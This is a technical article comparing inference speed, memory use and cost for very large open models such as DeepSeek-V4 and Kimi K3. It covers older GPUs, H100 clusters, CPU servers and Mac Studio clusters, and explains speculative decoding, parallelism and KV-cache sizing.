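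Eight H100s produced 56 tokens a second in the same test. Their higher memory bandwidth explains at most a 1.7-fold speedup, and CROZ attributes the gap mainly to software. The H100s could use FlashMLA, a fast kernel for DeepSeek's compressed attention, while the A100s had to use a slower, more general one. When the software is the same, speeds tend to scale with bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* compared two newer chips running the same 4-bit model and found a 1.70-fold difference in throughput, almost exactly the 1.67-fold difference in bandwidth.

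### DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight A800s

A developer called yobo2u got much higher speeds with a smaller model, the 0731 release of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test ran on eight A800s, the China version of the A100. FriendliAI, which hosts AI models, has a copy of the developer's account of the test.

The developer converted the non-expert weights from FP8 to BF16 and left the experts in MXFP4. The converted model takes about 173 GB. Three 80 GB chips could hold it, but yobo2u used tensor parallelism to split every layer across all eight, so each chip read only an eighth of the weights. The model ran on a patched version of SGLang.

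A single user got about 217 tokens a second, starting 0.3 seconds after sending the prompt. Sixteen simultaneous users got about 1,232 in total, or 77 each. The developer sent 900 requests, with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and reported no errors or timeouts. The developer didn't test more than 16 users, prompts longer than 128,000 tokens or the quality of the answers. A100s weren't tested either, but they have the same memory and arithmetic speed as the chips tested, and faster links, so they should do at least as well.

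### How speculative decoding works

Speed for a single user depends heavily on speculative decoding. A small draft model, or an extra module in the main model, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short input. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds the next token itself.

The method doesn't lower output quality if it uses a suitable rule for accepting guesses. It saves time because the chips read most of the weights once per pass instead of once per token. They read more experts in each pass, since different tokens use different ones. They also do more arithmetic, but an A800 serving one user has plenty of unused computing capacity.

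DSpark, the drafting method in yobo2u's test, guesses a block of tokens in parallel. The reported acceptance figures imply that it guessed five tokens per pass and that the model accepted three on average. The model adds one token itself, so each pass yielded about four tokens, and the server made about 54 passes a second. Without speculation, a single user would probably have got somewhat more than 54 tokens a second, because a pass without guesses is quicker.

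The gain from speculative decoding depends on how predictable the text is. In tests of a DSpark draft model for Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* reports about 4.7 accepted tokens per step for coding and 2.6 for creative writing. The gain also depends on the number of users. According to Epoch AI, speculation can triple decode throughput while bandwidth is the limit, but it doesn't help once arithmetic is the limit. Speculation doesn't speed up prefill either, so the overall gain is closer to 1.6 to 2 times.

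### Kimi K3 on 32 H100s

The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s on July 28, 2026, the day after Moonshot released the model's weights, and described the set-up and results in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Hyperstack rents out H100s, so it had a commercial reason to show that they could run the model, but the speeds it published are unflattering.

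Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB. Twenty 80 GB chips would have enough memory for the weights, but tensor parallelism has to divide the model evenly among the chips. The model has 96 attention heads and uses internal vectors of 7,168 numbers, so the number of chips must divide both. The largest number that does is 32. The next largest is 16, which would put about 98 GB on each chip. A pure tensor split on 80 GB chips therefore works only with 32 of them.

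Hyperstack used four servers, each with eight H100s in the PCIe version, a plug-in card with memory bandwidth of 2 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s. NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, connected the cards only in pairs. Other traffic within a server went through the slower PCIe connections, and traffic between servers went over ordinary Ethernet. The MXFP4 weights ran through Marlin. Each server took about 32 minutes to download the model, and the system was ready 11 minutes after launch.

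One user got 5.8 tokens a second. Four users got 14.0 in total, or 3.5 each. A short word problem about splitting a bill took 34 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting.

The 32 GPUs cost $64 an hour at the spot rate, for spare machines that the company can take back, and $80 at the normal rate. At the spot rate, a million output tokens would cost about $3,100 with one user and $1,300 with four. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* calculated $4.38 per million for a smaller model on well-tuned H100s with many users.

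Hyperstack measured single-user speed on three chat prompts and tested at most four requests at once, although the server would have accepted 49. More simultaneous requests would probably have raised total throughput considerably. Hyperstack left speculative decoding off and ran no accuracy benchmark.

For comparison, vLLM reports 111 tokens a second for one user of Kimi K3 on eight GB300s, Nvidia chips a step newer than the B200. That is 19 times as fast, also without speculative decoding. With DSpark, the GB300s reached 331 tokens a second.

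### Why the H100s ran slower than the A800s

A single user got 37 times as many tokens per second from yobo2u's A800s as from the H100s that Hyperstack used, even though the H100s are newer and have the same memory bandwidth per chip and more than twice the arithmetic speed.

Speculative decoding accounts for about a fourfold difference, because it gave the A800s four tokens per pass instead of one. Hyperstack's passes also took about nine times as long, at 172 milliseconds compared with 18 on the A800s.

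Active parameters don't directly explain the ninefold difference in speed. Kimi K3 has eight times as many as V4-Flash, which would account for most of the difference on equal hardware, but Hyperstack ran it on four times as many GPUs. Checking five guesses also roughly doubles the data that V4-Flash reads per pass. By the formula, both systems would therefore need about 2 milliseconds to read their weights at full bandwidth. Kimi K3's total size slows it down because the model has to be spread over several servers.

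The next table compares Epoch AI's corrected model with six single-user tests. The Kimi K3 estimates assume that everything outside the routed experts is stored in 16 bits, which means reading about 136 GB per token.

| Model and chips | Estimated time per pass | Measured time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, eight A800s | 12 ms | 18 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, eight H100s | 7 ms | 18 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, eight A100s | 9 ms | 44 ms |
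| Kimi K3, eight GB300s | 12 ms | 9 ms |
| Kimi K3, 16 H200s | 11 ms | 60 ms |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s | 12 ms | 172 ms |

Hyperstack's 32 H100s have the same combined memory bandwidth as the eight GB300s, 64 TB/s, so the formula gives the same estimate for both. The GB300s were faster than the estimate, and the H100s took 14 times as long. Communication, which the formula accounts for only roughly, probably took up most of the extra time.

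In tensor parallelism, each GPU calculates part of a layer's result, and the GPUs must add up their parts before continuing. This usually happens at least twice per layer. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so each token requires at least 186 exchanges among all 32 GPUs. If each took about 0.9 milliseconds, they would account for the full 172 milliseconds. An exchange involves only about 14 KB per token (7,168 numbers of two bytes), so in decode the delay of each exchange matters much more than the link's bandwidth.

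Converting 4-bit weights probably slows generation somewhat, but it can't explain most of the gap between Hyperstack's system and one with 16 H200s. Hyperstack lists conversion first among the causes of its low speed, and the H200 system's owner, who posted results for Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, also blames it for getting only 16.8 tokens a second. But both systems used Marlin on chips of the same generation with similar combined bandwidth, and the H200s were nearly three times as fast. The A800s also have to convert FP4 weights in software. The H200 system had two servers instead of four, and its owner configured it for Amazon's EFA network adapters, which can exchange data between servers with less delay than ordinary Ethernet.

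Slow links also limit prefill, but there the problem is the volume of data. When a server processes 8,000 tokens at once, each exchange moves about 115 MB. With two exchanges in each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, the total is about 14 GB. An A100's NVLink connection can carry that in less than a tenth of a second. A 100-gigabit Ethernet connection would take more than a second, which is longer than the arithmetic takes on eight A100s.

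For decode within one server, the A800's slower links should make little difference, since the exchanges are so small.

### Ways to speed up a multi-server system

An owner with slow links between servers could use pipeline parallelism, in which each server holds a block of complete layers and passes its output to the next. With four servers, a token's data would cross the network three times per pass through the model, instead of at every layer. The number of attention heads also wouldn't have to be divisible by the number of chips.

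SGLang's guide *Kimi K3* compares pipeline and tensor splitting for prefill on 16 GB200s, which belong to the B200's generation. With 32 requests at once, a full pipeline processed 4,550 input tokens a second per GPU, compared with 1,652 for a pure tensor split. With fewer than about eight requests, the pipeline couldn't keep all its stages busy, and a combination of tensor and expert splitting was faster.

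A pipeline would help Hyperstack's system mainly by cutting network delays, but nobody appears to have published a test of one on H100s. The Hugging Face user tried a pipeline on H200s in July with vLLM, another program for serving models, but it crashed. Nvidia's guide, also called *Kimi K3*, now lists a configuration for 32 H200s with four pipeline stages.

Speculation should help too, because the GPUs exchange results once per pass, however many tokens the model accepts. Hyperstack's 5.8 tokens a second could rise to 15 to 27 at the acceptance rates vLLM measured. These speeds are upper limits because they ignore the time spent drafting and reading more experts. InfiniBand, the low-delay network common in AI clusters, would shorten each exchange.

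Even tuned systems on H100-generation chips may still be much slower than the GB300s on this model. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* covers 35 configurations tested with vLLM on agentic coding tasks in August 2026, and lists no result at or above 30 tokens a second per user.

### Serving many users at once

A busy server uses each read of the weights for many users at once, so its total speed can be far higher than the speed a single user gets. Epoch AI's corrected formulas give an arithmetic limit of about 1,700 total output tokens a second for eight A100s running DeepSeek-V3, regardless of the number of users, when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

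Meituan's result was fairly close to that estimate. According to a copy of its model card on the mirror site hfjiasu, its 32 A100s produced 4,450 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1 in INT8, or about 1,100 for every eight chips. Meituan used different prompts and a different number format from those in the estimate, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

CROZ got far less in its test with up to 100 requests at once, where eight A100s produced 72 tokens a second and eight H100s produced 289. The A100 figure understates what the chips could do because it includes a long period at the end when only a few requests were still running. Judging by the reported times, the A100 server handled only about 23 requests at a time on average. Even so, the A100s averaged 248 milliseconds per token, 2.7 times as long as the H100s.

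The H20, Nvidia's later chip for China, performs much better than its arithmetic speed suggests. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes work with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs large clusters of H20s. With 4,096-token inputs and software the team tuned specifically for the H20, each server running DeepSeek-R1 processed 16,500 input tokens and produced 5,700 output tokens a second.

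H100s can run faster in a well-connected cluster. LMSYS measured 7,583 tokens a second per GPU for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on GB200s. It reported that this was 2.7 times the speed of an H100, which implies about 2,800 for the H100. A vLLM test on H200s with InfiniBand sustained 2,200 tokens a second per GPU, while Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3 with four users produced less than half a token a second per GPU. Kimi K3 is a heavier model and four users are very few, but the contrast shows that the chip alone determines little of the speed.

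Raising a chip's total output slows the responses each user gets. When SemiAnalysis required 50 tokens a second for each user of DeepSeek-R1, an H100 produced only 74 tokens a second in total. If the work can run overnight, an owner can accept slow responses and get much more output from the same machines.

Software can also waste most of a new chip's advantage. With 32 requests at once, the cloud company Lambda measured 1,262 tokens a second for V4-Flash on eight H100s and 1,222 on eight B200s. The B200s reached 1,469 with SGLang and speculative decoding. yobo2u's A800s produced about as much with 16 users, although their memory bandwidth is a quarter of the B200s'. The prompts differed, so the comparison is not direct, but Lambda's set-up evidently used little of the B200s' capability.

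Tuning can change speeds by even more than that. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput on one AMD chip rose 110-fold in 26 days. The early software had used a slow fallback for attention. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes a fivefold gain on GB300s between April and June 2026, partly from a form of speculative decoding. A poor early result on an old chip may therefore be due more to the software than to the chip.

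Far fewer tests have been published for V100s. E2E Networks' *NVIDIA A30 vs V100 for LLM inference* tested four V100s on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a comparable GPU-only test above 600 billion. On paper, sixteen 32 GB V100s could hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits and would have about 90% of the memory bandwidth and 80% of the 16-bit speed of eight A100s. But they would usually be split across two networked servers and would need kernels written for the V100.

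## Long reasoning and the memory it takes

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and on hard problems the working can be as long as a short novel. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, averages 86,100 output tokens on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. CROZ got 22 tokens a second from eight A100s, and at that speed such an answer would take 65 minutes.

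The reasoning also takes up memory, because the KV cache keeps growing until the answer is complete. Long answers therefore leave room for fewer users at once, and the machine's total output falls.

### How much memory a token takes

Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Each layer stores one key and one value per KV head for every token:

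bytes per token = layers × KV heads × head size × 2 × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open model from 2024, has 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. Each token's cache takes 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 516,096 bytes in 16-bit numbers. At 131,072 tokens, the longest text the model supports, one user's cache takes 68 GB, most of the memory on an 80 GB GPU.

The single shared vector that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 cache in each layer is called a latent vector, and the method latent attention:

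bytes per token = layers × latent width × bytes per number

The vector has 576 numbers, of which 512 hold the compressed keys and values and 64 record the token's position. With 61 layers, each token takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB. A text of 131,072 tokens needs 9.2 GB, about a seventh of what Llama needs.

### How many users fit on eight A100s

Eight A100s have 640 GB of memory. Suppose the weights and cache can use 90% of it, or 72 GB per GPU, and intermediate results need the rest. Llama's 4-bit weights take 203 GB and leave 373 GB for the cache, enough for five users with 131,072 tokens each. DeepSeek-R1's 4-bit weights take 336 GB and leave 240 GB, which should be enough for 26 such users.

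In practice, R1 may have room for only three full-length users. Tensor parallelism normally divides the cache by giving each GPU different KV heads, so with eight GPUs, each holds one of Llama's eight heads. Latent attention has only one shared vector, so every GPU needs a copy of it, as Finn explains in *Throughputmaxxing*. Each A100 has 30 GB left after loading its share of R1's weights, and each full-length user takes 9.2 GB on every GPU.

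The usual remedy is data-parallel attention, in which each GPU handles the attention for its own users and stores only their caches. Each GPU must then store a full copy of the attention weights, about 6 GB for R1 at 4 bits, but the node can serve far more users.

| Model and arrangement | Total room for cache | Users with 131,072 tokens | Users with 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, cache split by KV head | 720,000 tokens | 5 | 22 |
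| DeepSeek-R1, full cache on every GPU | 430,000 tokens | 3 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1, data-parallel attention | 2.8 million tokens | 16 | 88 |

Finn measured the effect with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four GH200s, whose GPUs perform about as well as H100s but have 96 GB of memory. Output rose from 5,856 to 12,802 tokens a second when Finn switched to data-parallel attention. Finn also gave the software slightly more memory in the second test, so the switch may not account for the whole gain.

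Keeping a full copy of the cache on each A100 also slows generation. With a 131,072-token text, each chip would have to read all 9.2 GB for every new token, which takes at least 4.6 milliseconds. Reading its share of the active weights takes only 1.2 milliseconds.

The problem is worst on many small GPUs. Sixteen 32 GB V100s could hold R1 at 4 bits, but by the same assumptions each would have less than 8 GB left. That is room for about 111,000 tokens, which is too little for even one user with a full-length context.

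### Designs that store less

DeepSeek-V4 reduces the cache by merging tokens. In about half of its layers, it combines every 4 tokens into one entry, and a small component called an indexer picks the entries most relevant to each new token (512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro). The other layers combine every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. The model also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve recent detail. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, at one million tokens V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache and 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2.

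The published settings give a rough estimate of the cache's size. Each entry has 512 numbers, 448 in FP8 and 64 in BF16, and takes 576 bytes. In the layers that merge 4 tokens into each entry, the indexer adds a 64-byte key, bringing the total to 640 bytes per entry, or 160 per token. The layers that merge 128 tokens need only 4.5 bytes per token. V4-Pro has about 30 layers of each kind, so its cache takes about 5 KB per token, or 5 GB for a million tokens.

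V4.1-Flash shares the cache between layers and stores most of it in 4-bit precision. Only 4 of its 40 layers create entries that cover the whole text, and most of the others reuse them. Each entry takes 356 bytes, including scales and the indexer's key. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. The total is 3 × 178 + 356 = 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure DeepSeek reports.

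Kimi K3 mixes two kinds of attention. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a recurrent method that keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. The other 24 use latent attention, so the model can still look up exact details from much earlier in the text. According to vLLM, one recurrent layer's summary takes about as much memory as a latent layer's cache for a few thousand tokens. The design therefore saves memory only on texts longer than that, and the saving grows with length.

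The table compares the growing part of each cache for one user. The first three models store it in 16-bit numbers.

| Model | Cache per token | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 68 GB | not supported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB | not supported |
| Kimi K3 | 28 KB | 3.6 GB | 29 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 0.6 GB | 5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.5 KB | 0.5 GB | 4 GB |
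| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.1 GB | 0.9 GB |

These designs help old chips more than new ones, because a smaller memory fills up sooner. They also need software that supports them on old chips, and yobo2u had to patch SGLang to run V4-Flash on A800s.

Even if a very long text fits, a model may use it poorly. Hugging Face's guide to *DeepSeek-V4* reports a test in which V4-Pro had to find the right one of eight similar passages. Its score stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at one million.

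### Kimi K3's million-token context on 32 H100s

Hyperstack wrote that its 32 H100s served Kimi K3 "with the full one million token context window intact", but its server log shows that the cache had room for only 140,352 tokens. The context length of 1,048,576 tokens in the log is the longest text the settings allow. All users' prompts and answers had to share the cache, so if the server had run the 49 simultaneous requests it was set to accept, each would have had fewer than 2,900 tokens on average. Every request Hyperstack showed was short, so none tested the limit.

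The log also shows why the room was so small. It records a 16-bit cache of 3.62 GB per GPU, counted in units of 2^30 bytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than ordinary gigabytes. Hyperstack doesn't state the width of K3's latent vector, but *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives 576 numbers for two earlier Kimi models. If K3 has the same width, its 24 latent-attention layers need:

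24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token

27,648 × 140,352 = 3.88 billion bytes = 3.61 GiB

This matches the log almost exactly, and it is the size of the complete cache. If the 32 GPUs had split the cache, each would have needed only 0.11 GiB, so every GPU must have held a full copy.

At 27,648 bytes per token, a cache for 1,048,576 tokens needs 27 GiB on each GPU. After startup, each GPU had 10.34 GiB free. Adding the existing cache and the 3.41 GiB set aside for the recurrent layers brings the total to 17.4 GiB, so reallocating all of that memory would not have made room for a million tokens.

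A different set-up might have worked. The GPUs could split the cache by position, so that each stores a different stretch of the text and needs less than 1 GiB. Data-parallel attention would not help with a single very long text, because one GPU would still have to store the whole cache for it. An 8-bit cache would need 13.5 GiB per GPU, which might just fit. The weights took up 59.6 GiB per GPU, whereas an even split of the downloaded files would take 45.4 GiB, so a more compact layout could free several gigabytes.

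### Compressing, offloading and reusing the cache

Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. As with weights, an A100 can convert the stored values to 16 bits just before using them. The same approach works at 4 bits, and DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash's main cache this way so that it would run on hardware without 4-bit arithmetic. However, DeepSeek trained the model to tolerate a 4-bit cache, and it kept the most recent tokens in FP8 because they proved sensitive to rounding. An older model may not tolerate the rounding as well.

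Shrinking the cache speeds up attention on an A100 only when memory bandwidth is the limit. With data-parallel attention, a GPU running R1 uses each cached vector for all 128 heads, which takes about 242 operations per byte at 16 bits. An A100 can do only 156 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic speed is the limit, and an 8-bit cache would save memory but no time. An H100 can do 295, so an 8-bit cache would make it slightly faster. With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, each GPU handles only 16 heads, so bandwidth is the limit on both chips and halving the cache saves time.

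Offloading moves the cache to the server's ordinary memory or to an SSD. This works well while a conversation is idle between user messages, because the GPU needs the cache back only once per turn. The GPU's PCIe connection to the rest of the server carries up to about 16 GB a second on a V100, 32 on an A100 and 64 on an H100. Fetching R1's 9.2 GB cache would take at least about 0.6 seconds on the V100, 0.3 on the A100 and 0.15 on the H100.

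Offloading is far slower while the model is generating text. R1's attention reads the whole cache for every token, so an A100 that had to fetch all 9.2 GB each time could produce at most about 3.5 tokens a second.

Prefix reuse saves computation as well as memory. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a long document or the earlier turns of a conversation, the server can load the stored cache instead of processing the text again. Eight A100s need about 17 seconds to process 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI's corrected formula. The resulting 7 GB cache can be loaded in about 0.2 seconds over the PCIe connection, or in under 3 seconds from an SSD that reads 3 GB a second. Old chips gain the most from skipping this computation because arithmetic is their weak point.

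Newer designs make reuse harder. Storing DeepSeek-V4's uncompressed recent tokens for every position would take about eight times as much space as storing the compressed entries. The server can discard them and recompute them when needed, but V4-Flash must then reprocess 5,504 tokens (43 layers × 128). V4.1-Flash reprocesses only the last 128, so the result is approximate. DeepSeek found almost no loss of quality but warns that untested cases could be worse.

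Kimi K3's recurrent layers overwrite their summaries with each token, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. vLLM automatically saves a copy at the end of each prompt and can also save copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. With that interval, if a request branches off just before the next saved point, the server must reprocess nearly 32,000 tokens. GPUs arranged like Hyperstack's would exchange about 85 GB of intermediate results to do this, which would take about 7 seconds over 100-gigabit Ethernet.

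### What longer reasoning buys

The gain from longer reasoning depends heavily on the task. V4.1-Flash accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100. In training, DeepSeek penalised long reasoning more heavily at low settings, so the model learned to reason more briefly at those settings. DeepSeek's tests compare settings of 25 and 100, and the model produces about 2.5 times as many output tokens at 100.

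| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena Apex | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Average of eight reasoning and knowledge tests, including Apex | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, software engineering | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 82.4% | 90.6% |

On Apex, the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by only 1.3 points. Settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the improvement while using less than half the tokens of the highest setting. The owner of a slow machine could therefore save more than half the waiting time and lose only a little accuracy on most tasks.

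Giving up reasoning altogether hurts performance much more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which runs well on eight A800s, has three modes. DeepSeek tested them on knowledge and reasoning tasks with limits of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Its tests of coding agents allowed up to 512,000 tokens.

| Test | No reasoning | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex, very hard mathematics | 1.0% | 19.1% | 33.0% |
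| HMMT February 2026, competition mathematics | 40.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 73.7% | 78.6% | 79.0% |

High mode is nearly as good as Max on most of these tasks, but not on the hardest mathematics. SWE-bench scores vary little between modes, partly because an agent can run code and read the results even without long reasoning.

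On easy questions, extra reasoning can add time without improving the answer. When Hyperstack repeated its bill-splitting problem at high effort, Kimi K3 used 184 reasoning tokens instead of 54 and took 57 seconds instead of 34, but gave the same answer.

### Late answers and impossible ones

A slow machine can produce the same answer as a fast one running the same model, but takes longer. The table shows how long an 86,100-token answer would take at three measured speeds, assuming the model doesn't slow down as the text grows.

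| System | Tokens a second | Time for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, eight A800s | 217 | 7 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, eight A100s | 22 | 65 minutes |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s | 5.8 | 4.1 hours |

Four hours may be acceptable for a mathematical proof or a review of stolen documents, but speed matters more when there is a deadline. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of long software projects, a single V4.1-Flash agent scored 10.5% with a one-hour limit and 28.2% with 20 hours. If the agent spent nearly all its time generating text, a machine 20 times slower would need 20 hours to reach about 10.5%.

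Too little memory can delay an answer or prevent it. Hyperstack's server had room for one 86,100-token answer with a prompt of up to about 54,000 tokens. It could have produced two such answers only one after the other, so the second user would have had to wait. A 500,000-token prompt would not have fit at all. The owner would have had to change the set-up, shorten the text or split it, and splitting may not work if the task depends on connections between distant passages.

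Stopping the model when memory runs out is a poor solution because a reasoning model usually gives its answer at the end. A lower effort setting is better because the model then tends to produce a shorter response from the start. Offloading can also let the model finish a response that would not otherwise fit in memory, but it is slow. At 3.5 tokens a second, 86,100 tokens would take nearly seven hours.

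With the newest designs, memory seldom forces this choice. Max mode on DeepSeek-V4 requires room for at least 384,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's guide. On V4-Flash, a cache of that length takes about 1.4 GB. After loading the model, eight A800s would each have about 50 GB free, enough for about 35 users at that length even if every GPU kept a full copy of every user's cache.

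## Used servers and Macs that run the largest open models

Hyperstack needed 32 H100s in four servers to run Kimi K3, but a single two-processor server can hold the model in ordinary computer memory. Some motherboards take 1.5 TB or more of this memory, either DDR4 or the newer DDR5. It is much slower than a GPU's memory, and server processors do much less arithmetic per second than GPUs.

Mixture-of-experts models suit these machines because they need a lot of storage but little computation per token. According to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3* has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token. The machine must store 2.8 trillion parameters but reads only 104 billion of them per token.

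### The speed limit for Kimi K3

When memory bandwidth is the limit, the highest possible decode speed is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB, or 26 GB at 2 bits. A server with two AMD EPYC processors and 16 channels of DDR4 can read about 300 GB/s in practice, according to a forum estimate. Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip has up to 512 GB of unified memory, which its CPU and GPU share. The developer Simon Willison lists its memory bandwidth as 819 GB/s.

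| Version of Kimi K3 | Read per token | DDR4 server | M3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits throughout | 52 GB | 5.8 tokens/s | 15.8 tokens/s |
| 2 bits throughout | 26 GB | 11.5 tokens/s | 31.5 tokens/s |
| A published "2-bit" file | 50 GB | 5.9 tokens/s | 16 tokens/s |

One Mac can't hold any of these versions, so several have to share the model. If they split each layer, their bandwidths add up.

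The last row is based on a file that Hugging Face user GrEarl published. According to *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the file stores the routed experts at 2.6 bits per weight and most of the rest at 4.5. The experts make up 96% of the file, but each token uses only 16 of the 896 in each layer, or about 16 GB, plus nearly all the other weights, or about 34 GB. Compressing the experts to 2 bits therefore saves a lot of memory but much less time, and it reduces accuracy somewhat.

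### Dividing the work between a CPU and a GPU

A small GPU can handle the weights that every token uses. K3's attention weights alone take about 72 GB at 16 bits, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), but in GrEarl's file everything outside the routed experts takes only 35 GB, which two 32 GB V100s could hold.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models on ordinary computers, has settings that put all layers on the GPU except the routed experts, which stay in main memory. In each layer, the GPU computes attention and chooses the experts. It sends the token's activations, a few kilobytes, to the CPU, which multiplies them by the chosen experts' weights and sends back the result. Moving the weights to the GPU instead would mean sending 16 GB per token over PCIe, which would take a full second on a V100.

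With this split, the DDR4 server takes about 53 milliseconds per token for the experts, and the V100s take 38 for the rest. This raises the maximum speed from 5.9 to 11 tokens a second.

KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University, divides the model in much the same way and can work with SGLang. It can also overlap the CPU's work with the GPU's. It is tuned for recent Intel server processors, which have circuits for matrix arithmetic. Processors from the DDR4 era lack those circuits, so an old server gains less from KTransformers.

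### What testers measured on servers

The most detailed test ran Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, on a 16-core EPYC 9175F with 768 GB of DDR5. *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference*, written by the machine's owner, reports 10 to 13 tokens a second on the CPU with a 4-bit version of the model and short texts. The memory's theoretical bandwidth of 614 GB/s would allow about 35 tokens a second. Running attention on an RTX PRO 6000, a new 96 GB workstation GPU, raised the speed to 19.6 tokens a second.

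Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises an unnamed user's test of a 2-bit version of Kimi K3 on a machine with 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. The machine read input at 50 to 70 tokens a second and produced output at about 4 tokens a second. The user noticed that output sped up over time, possibly because of memory swapping.

The machine probably read some of the weights from disk, because it had 832 GiB of memory, including the two cards. GrEarl's file takes up 865 GiB, and the same type of file in DevQuasar's *moonshotai.Kimi-K3-GGUF* takes up 940 GiB, though the tester may have had a smaller file. A user on the discussion page of Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* got 6.06 tokens a second from a workstation with 1 TB of DDR5 and an RTX PRO 6000.

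Generation is very slow when much of the model stays on disk. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports 0.23 tokens a second on a workstation with 512 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 6000s. WASTE, which its developers describe in a thread on the *Kimi K3* page, is designed for this situation but isn't much faster. It keeps the always-used weights in memory and fetches experts from the SSD as needed, and it ran K3 at about 0.32 tokens a second on a 64 GB MacBook Pro. Each token needs about 17 GB of experts, and the laptop's SSD reads less than 13 GB a second.

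Tests on truly old servers have used smaller models. In the Unsloth discussion, the owner of a DDR4 server with 768 GB of memory and a 16 GB Tesla T4, a GPU from 2018, reports running a 2-bit version of Kimi K2.7 Code at 2.5 tokens a second, and calls this slow but usable for overnight work. The Hugging Face user martossien ran GLM-4.7 at 6.1 tokens a second on two Xeon processors from 2016 plus two RTX 5090s.

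The DDR4 server in the calculations above comes from a forum post in another thread on the *Kimi K3* page, and the poster had not yet built it. The poster estimated that two EPYCs with 1.5 TB of DDR4 and two V100s would run the 4-bit model at 3 to 6 tokens a second. The ceiling for that set-up is about 8 tokens a second. If it reached the same share of its ceiling as the K2.5 test did without a GPU, it would produce about 3 tokens a second, at the bottom of the poster's range.

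### Linking Macs over Thunderbolt

Apple's MLX software can split a model across two or more Macs by tensor parallelism, so they also need a low-latency link. Until late 2025, Macs used a Thunderbolt cable as a fast Ethernet connection, and every message passed through the operating system's network software. macOS 26.2 added RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one Mac write directly into another's memory.

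*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that this raised Kimi K2's speed from 5 to 25 tokens a second. That saves 160 milliseconds per token, or about 1.3 milliseconds per exchange if each of the model's 61 layers needs two exchanges.

MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes how Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, ran Kimi K3 on four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. Six Thunderbolt 5 cables connected each Mac directly to the others. The compressed model kept all its experts and took up 817 GB, or about 2.4 bits per parameter. The cluster read input at 238 tokens a second and generated output at 14.7 tokens a second. That output speed was 2.5 times that of Hyperstack's 32 H100s serving a single user, although the H100s ran the uncompressed original.

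The cluster took four hours to build a web app. A cloud service took 15 minutes with the same prompt, but it used different models, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, so hardware alone doesn't explain the gap.

Two Macs might have enough room for K3, although MindStudio says they would not in practice. Together they would have 1,024 GB of memory, and K3's cache for a million tokens takes only 29 GB on each.

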